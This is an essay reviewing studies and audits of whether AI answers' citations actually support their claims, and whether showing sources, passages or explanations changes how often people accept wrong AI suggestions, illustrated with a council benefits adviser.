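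A verdict takes very little effort to read, but d depends on how good the verdict is. If the model that wrote the draft overlooked a clause beginning with "unless", a similar model checking the draft may overlook it too. A confident verdict also lowers p, which gives the adviser less reason to open the policy. Clear passages should therefore help people reject wrong suggestions, while verdicts should make them accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. Irons and colleagues use this distinction to explain why their participants accepted 86.5% of answers with generated explanations but 64.7% of those with retrieved passages, when about 70% of the answers were right.

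Showing a passage isn't entirely separate from giving a verdict, because choosing the passage involves some judgement. In that experiment, the software searched for passages using the words of the AI's answer, which may favour text that resembles the answer over an exception written in different words. Verdicts can also be useful if they reliably flag errors, since they would then reduce overreliance even among people who followed them blindly.

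### Citations as a credibility cue

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as weighing whether to check subconsciously, not by explicit calculation. But people may not weigh it at all. They may simply see a citation, take it as a sign of a reliable answer and move on. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recognise that sources could reduce overreliance if people click on them, or increase reliance if people read them as signs of credibility.

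*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) offers two reasons why an unopened citation might reassure people. One is social proof, the tendency to follow what others appear to endorse. The other draws on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which suggests that trusting someone means monitoring them less. On this view, being able to check a source may reassure people even if they never do.

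In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some groups saw citations to web pages that a search engine had matched to the answer, while others saw pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. One citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

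This fits both the idea of a credibility cue and the cost-benefit account. A citation may have lowered p, and participants had little to lose from a wrong answer to a question they had made up for a study. They also rated their trust in the answers but never had to accept or reject them. Trust was lower for the answers they checked, but doubt may have prompted the check or resulted from it.

To separate the two accounts, researchers could keep the citation's appearance the same and change something else:

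| Change | If people weigh costs and benefits | If the citation is only a quick cue |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens at section 4.2 instead of page 1 of a long PDF | They check more often once they learn this | No difference |
| A wrong reply costs the adviser more | They check more often | Little difference |
| Advisers find out that many of the citations are wrong | They expect more errors and check more often | They go on accepting at much the same rate |

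The maze bonus is some evidence for the second row, but those mazes had no citations. Researchers could also show a policy name with no passage or link. This would not make checking easier, so any rise in acceptance would have to come from people finding the name reassuring.

If advisers weigh the effort of checking, a link that opens at the right clause should lead them to check more drafts. If they accept a draft as soon as they see a policy name, a better link won't help, because they won't click it. The designer would then have to make the error itself hard to miss, as the blue path did, for instance by highlighting a savings figure in the draft that differs from the policy.

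## Audits of whether cited sources support the answer

An adviser who accepts citations without reading them takes a much bigger risk if a third of them don't support the draft than if nearly all do. Researchers estimate how often citations support a system's answers through audits, in which they compare the answers with the cited sources. Their results vary widely. Estimates of the share of supported statements range from 57% to 89% for one Google product, probably in part because the auditors used different counting rules.

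### How an audit works

The auditor splits each answer into single statements, opens the source cited for each one, and judges whether it is enough to establish the statement. Citation recall is then the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose a longer version of the hardship fund draft makes five statements and gives six citations:

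| Statement in the draft | Citation | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The savings limit is £10,000 | Section 4.2 | Yes |
| Applicants must live in the borough | Section 3.1 | Yes |
| The council decides within ten working days | Section 7.1 | Yes |
| The client won't have to repay the award | Section 6.3 | Yes |
| | Staff leaflet | No, it doesn't mention repayment |
| The client can apply again after six months | Section 6.5 | No, it says 12 months |

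Four of the five statements have full support, so recall is 80%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 67%. A system can raise its precision score just by citing less. If the model had given no source for the last statement, precision would rise to 80% because only five citations would remain, while recall would still be 80%.

An answer can also gain citation precision by citing sources for facts nobody doubts. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites several documents for the book's title and for its being a novel, but none for the length of the coma. An auditor who averaged over all the citations could score this answer highly, although the one fact the user asked for has no source.

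Auditors also have to decide how to treat pages they can't open, and whether a statement passes if the page that supports it is cited elsewhere in the answer.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's Gemini model writes AI Overviews, the summaries with links that appear above search results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, searched Google for 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. The HallOumi classifier compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it and classed 47% as supported. After correcting for the classifier's errors, the researchers estimated 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake that appeared on none of the cited pages.

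The 56.7% support rate covers only the cited statements that the researchers could check, which were about half of all statements. Another 21% were factual claims with no citation. If those count as failures, as they do in citation recall, the support rate drops to about 40%. Overviews with no citations at all were most common on high-risk questions, where a bad answer could do the most harm. They made up 17.6% of overviews on those questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

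Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found far fewer failures. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. A language model checked 98,020 claims from these overviews and classified 11.0% as unsupported. No cited page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of cases, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages contradicted each other in 1.4%. The 89% that passed includes 4.4% that the cited pages supported only in broader or less specific terms.

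Some of that 11% may be the audit's own error. The software didn't read pages on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would be 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the software fetched the pages, so more than half of the claims on climate topics failed.

The audit was lenient in one respect, because it checked each claim against every page cited anywhere in the overview, typically eight pages. A claim could pass even if the page linked beside it didn't mention it. The 11% therefore doesn't measure how often a reader who clicks the nearest link will find that the page doesn't support the claim.

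Even when few claims lack support, most answers can contain at least one unsupported claim. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, and only 42% of overviews had support for every claim.

Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, audited Google's AI Overviews in 2026 using short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. Cited pages supported 67% of 4,876 claims. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Errors in the benchmark's answers would distort a count of correct overviews, but not the 67%, which depends only on the claims and the cited pages.

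The gap is widest on health. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found it for 57% of cited health statements. Google may have changed the product in the months between the studies. The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Harder questions seem unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points, because the classifier's support rate within the HealthBench sample fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex.

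HallOumi's strictness explains only part of the gap. When people rechecked 100 of the HealthBench statements, they found support for 67, more than HallOumi's 54 but still far below 95%. The rule about which pages count probably matters too, though nobody has run both methods on the same answers.

A council shouldn't use any of these figures for its own tool, which searches a few hundred policies instead of the web. The council can run a small audit instead. If the cited sources support 180 of 200 randomly chosen statements from the tool's drafts, the true rate is probably between 85% and 93%.

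### Research agents and chatbots

Deep research agents run many searches and then write a long report with links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. They checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts it was cited for. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 and 94% of its pages were on topic, yet they supported only 48% of the facts. An adviser who opened such a link and glanced at the heading could wrongly assume that the page supported the fact.

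When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained almost as reliable and relevant as before. They suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which source.

Their scoring was harsh, however. A link at the end of a passage counted as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, even if it applied only to the last one. Each source was also judged separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail on both. A language model made the judgements, and the researchers, who work at the consultancy PwC, reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand but report no agreement rate. The paper reports 130 queries, but its success rates are all consistent with 30 queries per model.

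Scores were much better on DeepResearch Bench, another test, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on that test was 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. The two tests used different models and scoring rules, so comparing their figures can't show whether citations have got worse.

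In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* describes these problems as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The EBU and BBC report a rate of 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. These are shares of answers, so they aren't comparable with the 11% of claims in Xu and colleagues' audit. The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their reporting, but human assessors avoid the errors of an automatic checker.

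Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 specialists use Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat in 90-minute sessions. They asked questions from their own fields, so they could often tell whether an answer was right before they opened a source. All 21 complained of citations that didn't support the statement. One said a statement was true but didn't seem to be in the source. Eighteen also complained of claims with no citation. The sessions show which problems experts notice, but not how often those problems occur.

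*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic audit of whether cited sources support an answer. For each answer, the software fills in two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other marks which sources actually support it. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement, so precision is 4/7, or 57%. The second grid has ten marks, so the answer made only four of ten possible supported citations, which gives a score of 40% for what the paper calls thoroughness. Thoroughness is stricter than recall because it counts every supporting source the answer could have cited, while recall requires only enough sources to establish each statement.

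An audit in August 2025 tested nine systems on 303 questions. Citation precision was 40% to 68% for three AI search engines. GPT-5 scored 31% in web search mode and 79% in deep research mode, so the way a product uses a model can matter as much as the model.

Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research agent had a citation precision of 58%, yet 98% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the software had classed as irrelevant. The audit is stronger evidence that citations often fail to support the statements they accompany than it is for any ranking of the products.

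### Five ways a citation can fail

Audits of support detect some failures and count others as successes.

| Failure | Example in the hardship fund draft | Result in a support audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The draft cites a policy the council never wrote | Fails, or drops out because the auditor can't open it |
| Broken link | The policy exists but the council has moved the page | Often drops out |
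| Real source, no support | The draft says six months and the policy says 12 | Fails |
| Outdated source | The old policy supports £10,000, but the limit is now £8,000 | Passes |
| Omitted contrary passage | Section 4.2 sets the limit, but section 4.5 excludes students | Passes |

An invented source and a broken link may produce the same error page, but only the broken link can lead to good evidence once someone repairs it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that commercial models and research agents fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, and argues that audits of whether sources support an answer overstate reliability when they assume that every cited page exists. DeepTRACE, for example, left out the roughly 15% of addresses that its software couldn't read, though some of those were real pages behind a paywall.

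Earlier research also found this problem. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had found AI search tools fabricating links and citing copied or syndicated versions of news articles. According to Venkit and colleagues, a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang showed that such systems often cited sources inaccurately.

A source's reputation doesn't help much in spotting real sources that don't support the claim. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims.

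The evidence on outdated sources is more limited. EBU's assessors found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, but this figure combines outdated information with invented details. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that one assistant still named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's Secretary General after Mark Rutte had taken over. A specialist observed by Venkit and colleagues noticed that an answer cited a source about Windows 10 when it needed one about a newer system. Agnoli and colleagues scored pages for "currency" by checking whether they displayed their original and revision dates, so a superseded guideline that clearly showed both dates would pass.

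To measure this failure, an auditor needs to know which rule was in force when the question was asked. The score would be the share of statements that the cited version supports but the rule in force doesn't. A council could ask its tool about 50 rules that changed in the past year and check the answers and citations against its own version history. The earlier test of retrieval from multiple versions of software documentation is similar, but it scored the answers and not their citations.

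**Omitted contrary passages.** In the sessions with specialists, 19 of the 21 participants complained that the system picked out the parts of a source that suited the question. One opened a source that gave arguments on both sides and found that the answer used only one side's. DeepTRACE later found that 55% to 95% of the research agents' answers to debate questions were one-sided, though this doesn't show that the cited pages contained the other side.

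An ordinary audit misses such omissions because the auditor starts from a statement and looks for text that supports it. To find them, the auditor has to read the source first and ask what else the answer should have said. Agnoli and colleagues came closer to this by having a model score the overviews against checklists written by doctors. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and outright errors for 11%. An overview could leave out a symptom that needs hospital care even if every sentence in it matched its source.

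### Support, accuracy and faithfulness

An unsupported statement is often true. Oumi's results can be rearranged to show how much an unsupported claim reveals about the answer as a whole:

| Share of all claims | Supported by cited pages | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| In correct overviews | 63% | 29% |
| In incorrect overviews | 4% | 4% |

About 12% of the unsupported claims came from incorrect overviews, compared with 6% of the supported ones. Unsupported claims were therefore about twice as likely to come from a wrong answer, but most still came from correct answers. An adviser who rejected every draft with a bad citation would reject many good replies, so it makes more sense to look for a better source first.

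In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation between an overview's support rate and its score on the doctors' checklists. Overviews without citations scored 40% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39%. One possible explanation is that Gemini writes mostly from its training and finds matching pages afterwards. Another is that the cited pages were out of date or inconsistent with medical consensus. The researchers say that telling these explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

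If Gemini did find the pages afterwards, its citations were unfaithful, because those pages had no effect on what it wrote. This matters to an adviser who checks some citations and trusts the rest, but not to one who reads every cited passage. Three good citations are stronger evidence that the fourth sentence also follows the policy if the model worked from the policy than if it wrote from memory and then searched for similar wording.

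Faithfulness also matters when the source is too difficult to judge quickly. Wallat and colleagues mention legal and medical documents, where judging whether a passage supports a statement can require a detailed understanding of the text. People who can't make that judgement may take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document, even if it didn't.

### Checking support with a second model

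No organisation can have people check every citation, so most of these audits used software. The software gives a second model the statement and the source's text, and that model returns a label such as "supported" or "unsupported". A panel could show the same label beside each sentence of a draft, but whether that would help depends on the second model's errors.

Agnoli and colleagues published enough detail to work these out for HallOumi, from 100 statements that people also judged:

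| | People found support | People found no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker said "supported" | 51 | 3 | 54 |
| Checker said "unsupported" | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The checker wrongly approved 3 of the 33 unsupported statements (9%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 67 supported ones (24%).

Some other checkers have done better and some worse. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the model's label matched the human one in 98 of 100 cases, and in the other two the model was too generous. But people judged each claim against the references the model had matched to it, so the test could miss cases where the model overlooked a relevant page. DeepTRACE's checker, GPT-5, had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgements on 100 tasks. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, AttributionBench, on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored about 80%. That model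 is now old, but results also vary among the newer checkers, which suggests that each one needs testing on the documents it will handle.

Suppose the adviser's tool produces 1,000 statements, 900 of them with support, and a checker with HallOumi's error rates labels them all. It flags 306 as unsupported, and about 215 of those flags are false alarms. It labels the other 694 "supported", and only nine of those labels are wrong. (The rate behind the nine rests on three cases, so the true number could plausibly be as low as 2 or as high as 24.)

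The adviser would soon learn that the "supported" label is almost always right and that most warnings are wrong, and both lessons discourage checking. The nine false "supported" labels would do the most damage, because they remove the reason to open a source that would have exposed the error. Whether the tool still prevents more errors than it lets through depends on how many passages the adviser would have read without the label.

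A correct "supported" label can also mislead. A checker given only the cited passage will approve the £10,000 limit from the old policy after the council has lowered it, and will approve a sentence based on section 4.2 without taking section 4.5 into account. Readers might take a green tick to mean that the whole reply is right, so the label should be worded more narrowly, such as "the quoted passage matches this sentence".

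The panel could also show the words that the checker relied on. Xu and colleagues required their model to return this evidence with every label. An adviser who sees "12 months" highlighted beside a sentence that gives six months can quickly overrule the label.

### Whether anyone opens the source

An audit describes what a careful reader would find after opening every source, but most readers don't open them all. In the sessions with specialists, the answers cited three sources on average and participants clicked on about one, compared with nearly four of Google's ordinary results. They clicked on an average of 0.5 citations when they agreed with the slant of the question and 1.7 when they disagreed. The researchers had encouraged these experts to explore the results in depth while thinking aloud, so people at work with a queue of clients may well click less.

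## Experiments on whether sources reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions

Researchers can test whether sources reduce overreliance when few readers open them by showing people right and wrong answers, some with sources, and counting how many wrong ones they accept. Kim and colleagues did this with web links and found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when links were present. Other researchers found that citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are broken or irrelevant. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things and used sources of different quality.

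### Web links beside an answer

Kim and colleagues began with a small study in which 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant gave the same wrong answer. The participants then tried the questions again using follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. In a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant believed the answer until checking the sources.

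The main experiment had 308 US participants, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. An invented AI system called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answers came with three links, an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

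| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Links cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points when the answers had no explanation and by about six when they had one. People also seemed to accept more right answers when the answers had links. That increase wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the links clearly affected right and wrong answers differently. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

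The researchers counted an answer as accepted if the participant's final answer matched Theta's, so the high figures for wrong answers include many people who would have chosen the same answer without Theta. This probably explains why participants who saw neither links nor an explanation accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The comparison between answers with and without links is still fair, because the researchers assigned the links to questions at random.

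Whether links work better with or without an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. When Theta was right half the time, people gave slightly more correct answers with links alone (52.6%) than with links and an explanation (51.5%). If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would give 74.2% correct answers with links and an explanation, and 69.2% with links alone. But they would still accept more of the AI's wrong answers when they saw the explanation, and a benefits office might care more about those errors.

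Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked one on all four questions that had them. Participants clicked in 26% of the cases where they could. They also didn't click more often when Theta was wrong. When there was no explanation, they clicked 28.2% of the time if Theta was right and 27.9% if it was wrong.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. So people who opened at least one page still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the pages were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate. One reason may be that the links came without quoted passages, so people had to find the relevant fact themselves. For the Brazil question, two of the three links led to pages about Brazil alone, but readers also needed the continent's population.

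Participants chose whether to click, so the gap between 37.0% and 24.2% doesn't measure the effect of clicking. Careful people may click more, which would exaggerate the benefit, or people who already know the answer may click less, which would understate it. The ten-point fall is better evidence because it comes from comparing randomly assigned conditions. It measures the effect of offering links to everyone, including the majority who never opened one.

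When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of this increase may be justified, because it includes people who read a source and rejected Theta's answer. But 68% accepted the wrong answer. If their confidence had stayed at 4.92, the people who rejected it would have needed to average about 6.5 to produce the overall average of 5.43. The links probably also made some people surer of a wrong answer. Participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no sources.

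People could sometimes catch an error without opening anything. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This gap is larger than the effect of links, although the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Readers only needed to compare numbers already on the screen. An adviser could similarly notice that a draft gives one savings limit and a quoted passage gives another.

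### Full articles, passages and generated explanations

Showing the relevant passage saves people from having to search for it, as they would with a bare link. Irons and colleagues tested different kinds of support by asking 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The questions covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. One group could open the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third a generated explanation.

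All three groups judged most answers correctly, and their overall scores didn't differ statistically significantly. But the groups differed greatly in overreliance, which we can calculate from the published acceptance rates and shares of correct judgements.

Both figures include the right answers that people accepted. The acceptance rate also includes the wrong answers they accepted, while the share of correct judgements includes the wrong answers they rejected. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore removes the right answers and leaves the difference between wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. If exactly 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, those two numbers must add up to 30, so:

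**wrong answers accepted = (30 + acceptance rate − correct judgements) ÷ 2**

For the full article, this gives (30 + 71.5 − 85.7) ÷ 2, or 7.9 wrong answers accepted per 100 answers. Dividing by 30 gives an overreliance of 26%. The remaining mistakes must be right answers that people rejected.

| | Full article | Three passages | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
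| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Overreliance (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Under-reliance (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The derived figures are approximate because the share of wrong answers averaged 30% but may have varied between groups. If the true share in a group was 28% or 33%, its overreliance figure would change by less than three points. In the published analysis, people also caught significantly fewer errors with explanations than with passages or the full article. The gap between passages and the full article is smaller and less certain.

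When 70% of the answers are right, an acceptance rate near 70% can also make people seem more accurate than they are, because accepting wrong answers offsets rejecting right ones. Per 100 answers, people with the full article accepted 7.9 wrong ones and rejected 6.4 right ones, so their acceptance rate was 71.5%.

Showing passages instead of the full article led to about two fewer accepted errors per 100 answers, but nearly five more needless rejections. Ignoring the time saved, passages would be the better choice if accepting an error does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That is probably true for advisers replying to clients, since wrongly rejecting a draft wastes a few minutes, while a wrong reply may cause a client to miss a payment.

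In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues found that the extra rejections were mainly of harder answers, such as lists and summaries that combined several parts of an article. For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. People with passages accepted fewer of the harder answers than people with the full article, which may be because the three paragraphs didn't fully cover them. If so, an adviser might reject a correct draft about residence, income and savings because the panel quotes only the savings rule.

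The explanations were probably more persuasive because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prompted the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. People who thought they were reading an independent check had some reason to follow it. The 60% may therefore be too high for explanations that users know are one-sided.

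*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which Si and colleagues (2024) had some people check claims with a chatbot's help and others by reading Wikipedia passages. The chatbot group worked faster and was about as accurate overall, but people who read ChatGPT's explanations did worse when the chatbot was wrong. The study had only 16 participants per condition.

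Errors were also easier to catch with the passages in the experiment by Irons and colleagues than they would be with those in many real panels. The wrong answers often had little in common with the article. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, and another replaced camera traps with drones. It would be harder to notice that a draft leaves out one exception. The participants also knew they had the right article, whereas an adviser may be looking at the wrong policy.

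### Panels that people read and panels they can ignore

The two experiments differ in whether participants had to look at the evidence. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's data on an article if the participant never opened the full text, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers, or finished in under 30 seconds. They replaced anyone whose data were excluded for two or more of the three articles. Their figures therefore describe people who opened nearly all the passages or explanations they were given.

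Kim and colleagues included people who never clicked a link, so their results are closer to what happens when a busy adviser can ignore the panel. A council that introduces quoted passages shouldn't expect overreliance as low as 19% if most advisers won't read them. But a passage already on the screen is easier to read than a web page behind a link, so more people may look at it.

The experiment by Irons and colleagues had no group that received neither passages nor explanations. It can show that people who read passages caught more errors than people who read explanations, but not how many they would have caught without either. The experiment by Kim and colleagues included this comparison, but only for links. Neither experiment shows how much a panel of quoted passages reduces overreliance when people can ignore it.

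### Citations and trust

The case against citations comes mostly from studies of trust and preference. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

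People who saw references trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them. Invented, broken or otherwise invalid references increased both as much as valid ones did. The researchers kept the wording of the answers the same, so the references must have caused the increase.

However, references significantly raised trust in answers on only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for those who didn't work in technology.

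Li and Aral's experiment shows that a reference can make an answer more believable without providing any evidence. It doesn't show how often this leads people to act on a false answer, because Li and Aral didn't plant errors in the answers and measure how often people accepted them. A participant who trusts a correct answer more because of a broken link does so for a bad reason, but hasn't accepted anything wrong.

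In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, random citations raised trust, and relevant ones raised it more. This seems to show that citation quality matters, although participants rarely hovered over a citation to see its address, so a random one usually looked exactly like a relevant one. The few checks may still have affected trust in later answers, because 83 of the 197 people with citations checked at least once, and those who found an irrelevant address may have become less trusting. When people checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

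When Ding and colleagues compared zero, one and five citations, they treated about 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent. One person's ten ratings are likely to resemble each other, so the test makes the result look more certain than it is.

*Search Arena* (2025) analyses preferences rather than trust. On its platform, people compare answers from two AI systems that can search the web and choose the one they prefer. They tended to prefer answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations were linked to preference almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant link to preference.

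This suggests that many people don't separate good citations from bad ones when comparing answers. But nobody added citations at random, so answers with many citations may also differ in other ways that people like, such as being more detailed. People may also prefer an answer without believing it. The result is more useful as a warning to developers, because a company that chooses designs by user votes could end up adding useless citations.

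### Searching beyond the supplied sources

Outside an experiment, people can check an answer without using the sources beside it. Yazan and colleagues studied this with 199 participants, who each answered six multiple-choice questions. For each question, a chatbot displayed an answer with working links. Half of the answers were wrong. A button below each answer opened Google results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

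Participants rarely used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for only 1% of visits to pages that weren't AI tools, although that total appears to include Google's results pages. An independent search was one click away, and people may have preferred it to sources chosen by the system they were checking. A panel could therefore look useless in a click log even if its users check many of the answers in other ways.

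Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were no more likely to visit an ordinary web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Clicks on Theta's links followed the same pattern. Participants checked more often when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot, but rejecting answers for this reason also led them to reject some right ones.

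Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict better answers, even when the chatbot was wrong. Links helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the results may differ because the two studies used very different questions. Yazan and colleagues chose questions that chatbots had handled poorly because sources were partial or conflicting, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so participants could easily find a page that supported a wrong answer. Participants also chose how much to search, so those who struggled with a question may have visited more pages.

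Visits to other AI tools predicted better answers overall, but the relationship was clear only when the chatbot was right. A second AI may therefore have helped people accept right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones. People also agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers when it gave the same answers in a friendly tone, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!"

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), non-expert participants judged claims and an AI system's verdicts on them, and could easily inspect the evidence behind each verdict. The researchers varied the type of explanation, the AI's certainty and whether its advice was correct. Participants used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they also saw an explanation in ordinary language. They returned to the evidence when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

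The experiment by Kim and colleagues showed a similar but weaker pattern. People clicked somewhat less often when an explanation was present, though the difference could be due to chance. An explanation may make the evidence seem unnecessary. Skipping the evidence would be a reasonable way to save time if people could tell which explanations were flawed, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may contain no obvious flaw.

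Warren and colleagues also deliberately left out the names of the sources, so the experiment can't show whether names would have helped participants. Participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were, so people evidently want to know where a passage comes from.

### Why the results differ

A panel can raise trust in most wrong drafts and still reduce the number that people accept. This can happen if it slightly reassures people who don't open the source, and leads enough of those who do to reject drafts they would otherwise have accepted.

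In an invented example, advisers accept 70% of wrong drafts when there is no panel. With a panel, those who don't open the source feel slightly reassured and accept 75%. Those who open it accept only 25% if the source exposes the error, but 90% if it appears to support the wrong draft, as an outdated policy might. The panel's effect in this example depends on whether advisers open the source and what it shows them.

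| Share of wrong drafts where the adviser opens the source | Accepted if the source exposes the error | Accepted if the source appears to support the draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 70% | 77% |
| 25% | 63% | 79% |
| All | 25% | 90% |

If advisers open the source for a quarter of the wrong drafts, a good source reduces overreliance from 70% to 63%. For the other three quarters, the panel only makes the draft more convincing. Average trust measured in a survey could therefore be higher even though fewer wrong replies reach clients.

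In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a source about a quarter of the time, much as in the first column of figures. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, nearly everyone opened the evidence. The studies by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues are mainly evidence of the reassurance, which is the difference between 70% and 75% in the example. They don't provide a figure for it, because a higher trust rating can't be converted into a number of accepted errors.

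The second column of figures is the most worrying for policy work, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. In the two acceptance experiments, people could generally use the underlying material to find out that an answer was wrong. Theta's links led to mostly accurate pages, and the news articles contained the right answers. The study by Yazan and colleagues was the closest test, because some web pages contained the same mistake as the chatbot's answer, and searching the web didn't predict better answers. But the study didn't assign people to read misleading pages, so it can't show how many errors such pages cause.

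None of these experiments tested update dates either. A test would have to include outdated sources, because a date can only help participants catch errors that come from outdated information.

### Professionals at work

The experiments recruited members of the public, not professionals doing their own work. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators might be less willing to accept generated explanations, because they care more about data quality and know how the documents are structured. A benefits adviser might likewise notice a wrong savings limit without reading the panel, so the panel would prevent fewer additional errors even if the adviser used it well.

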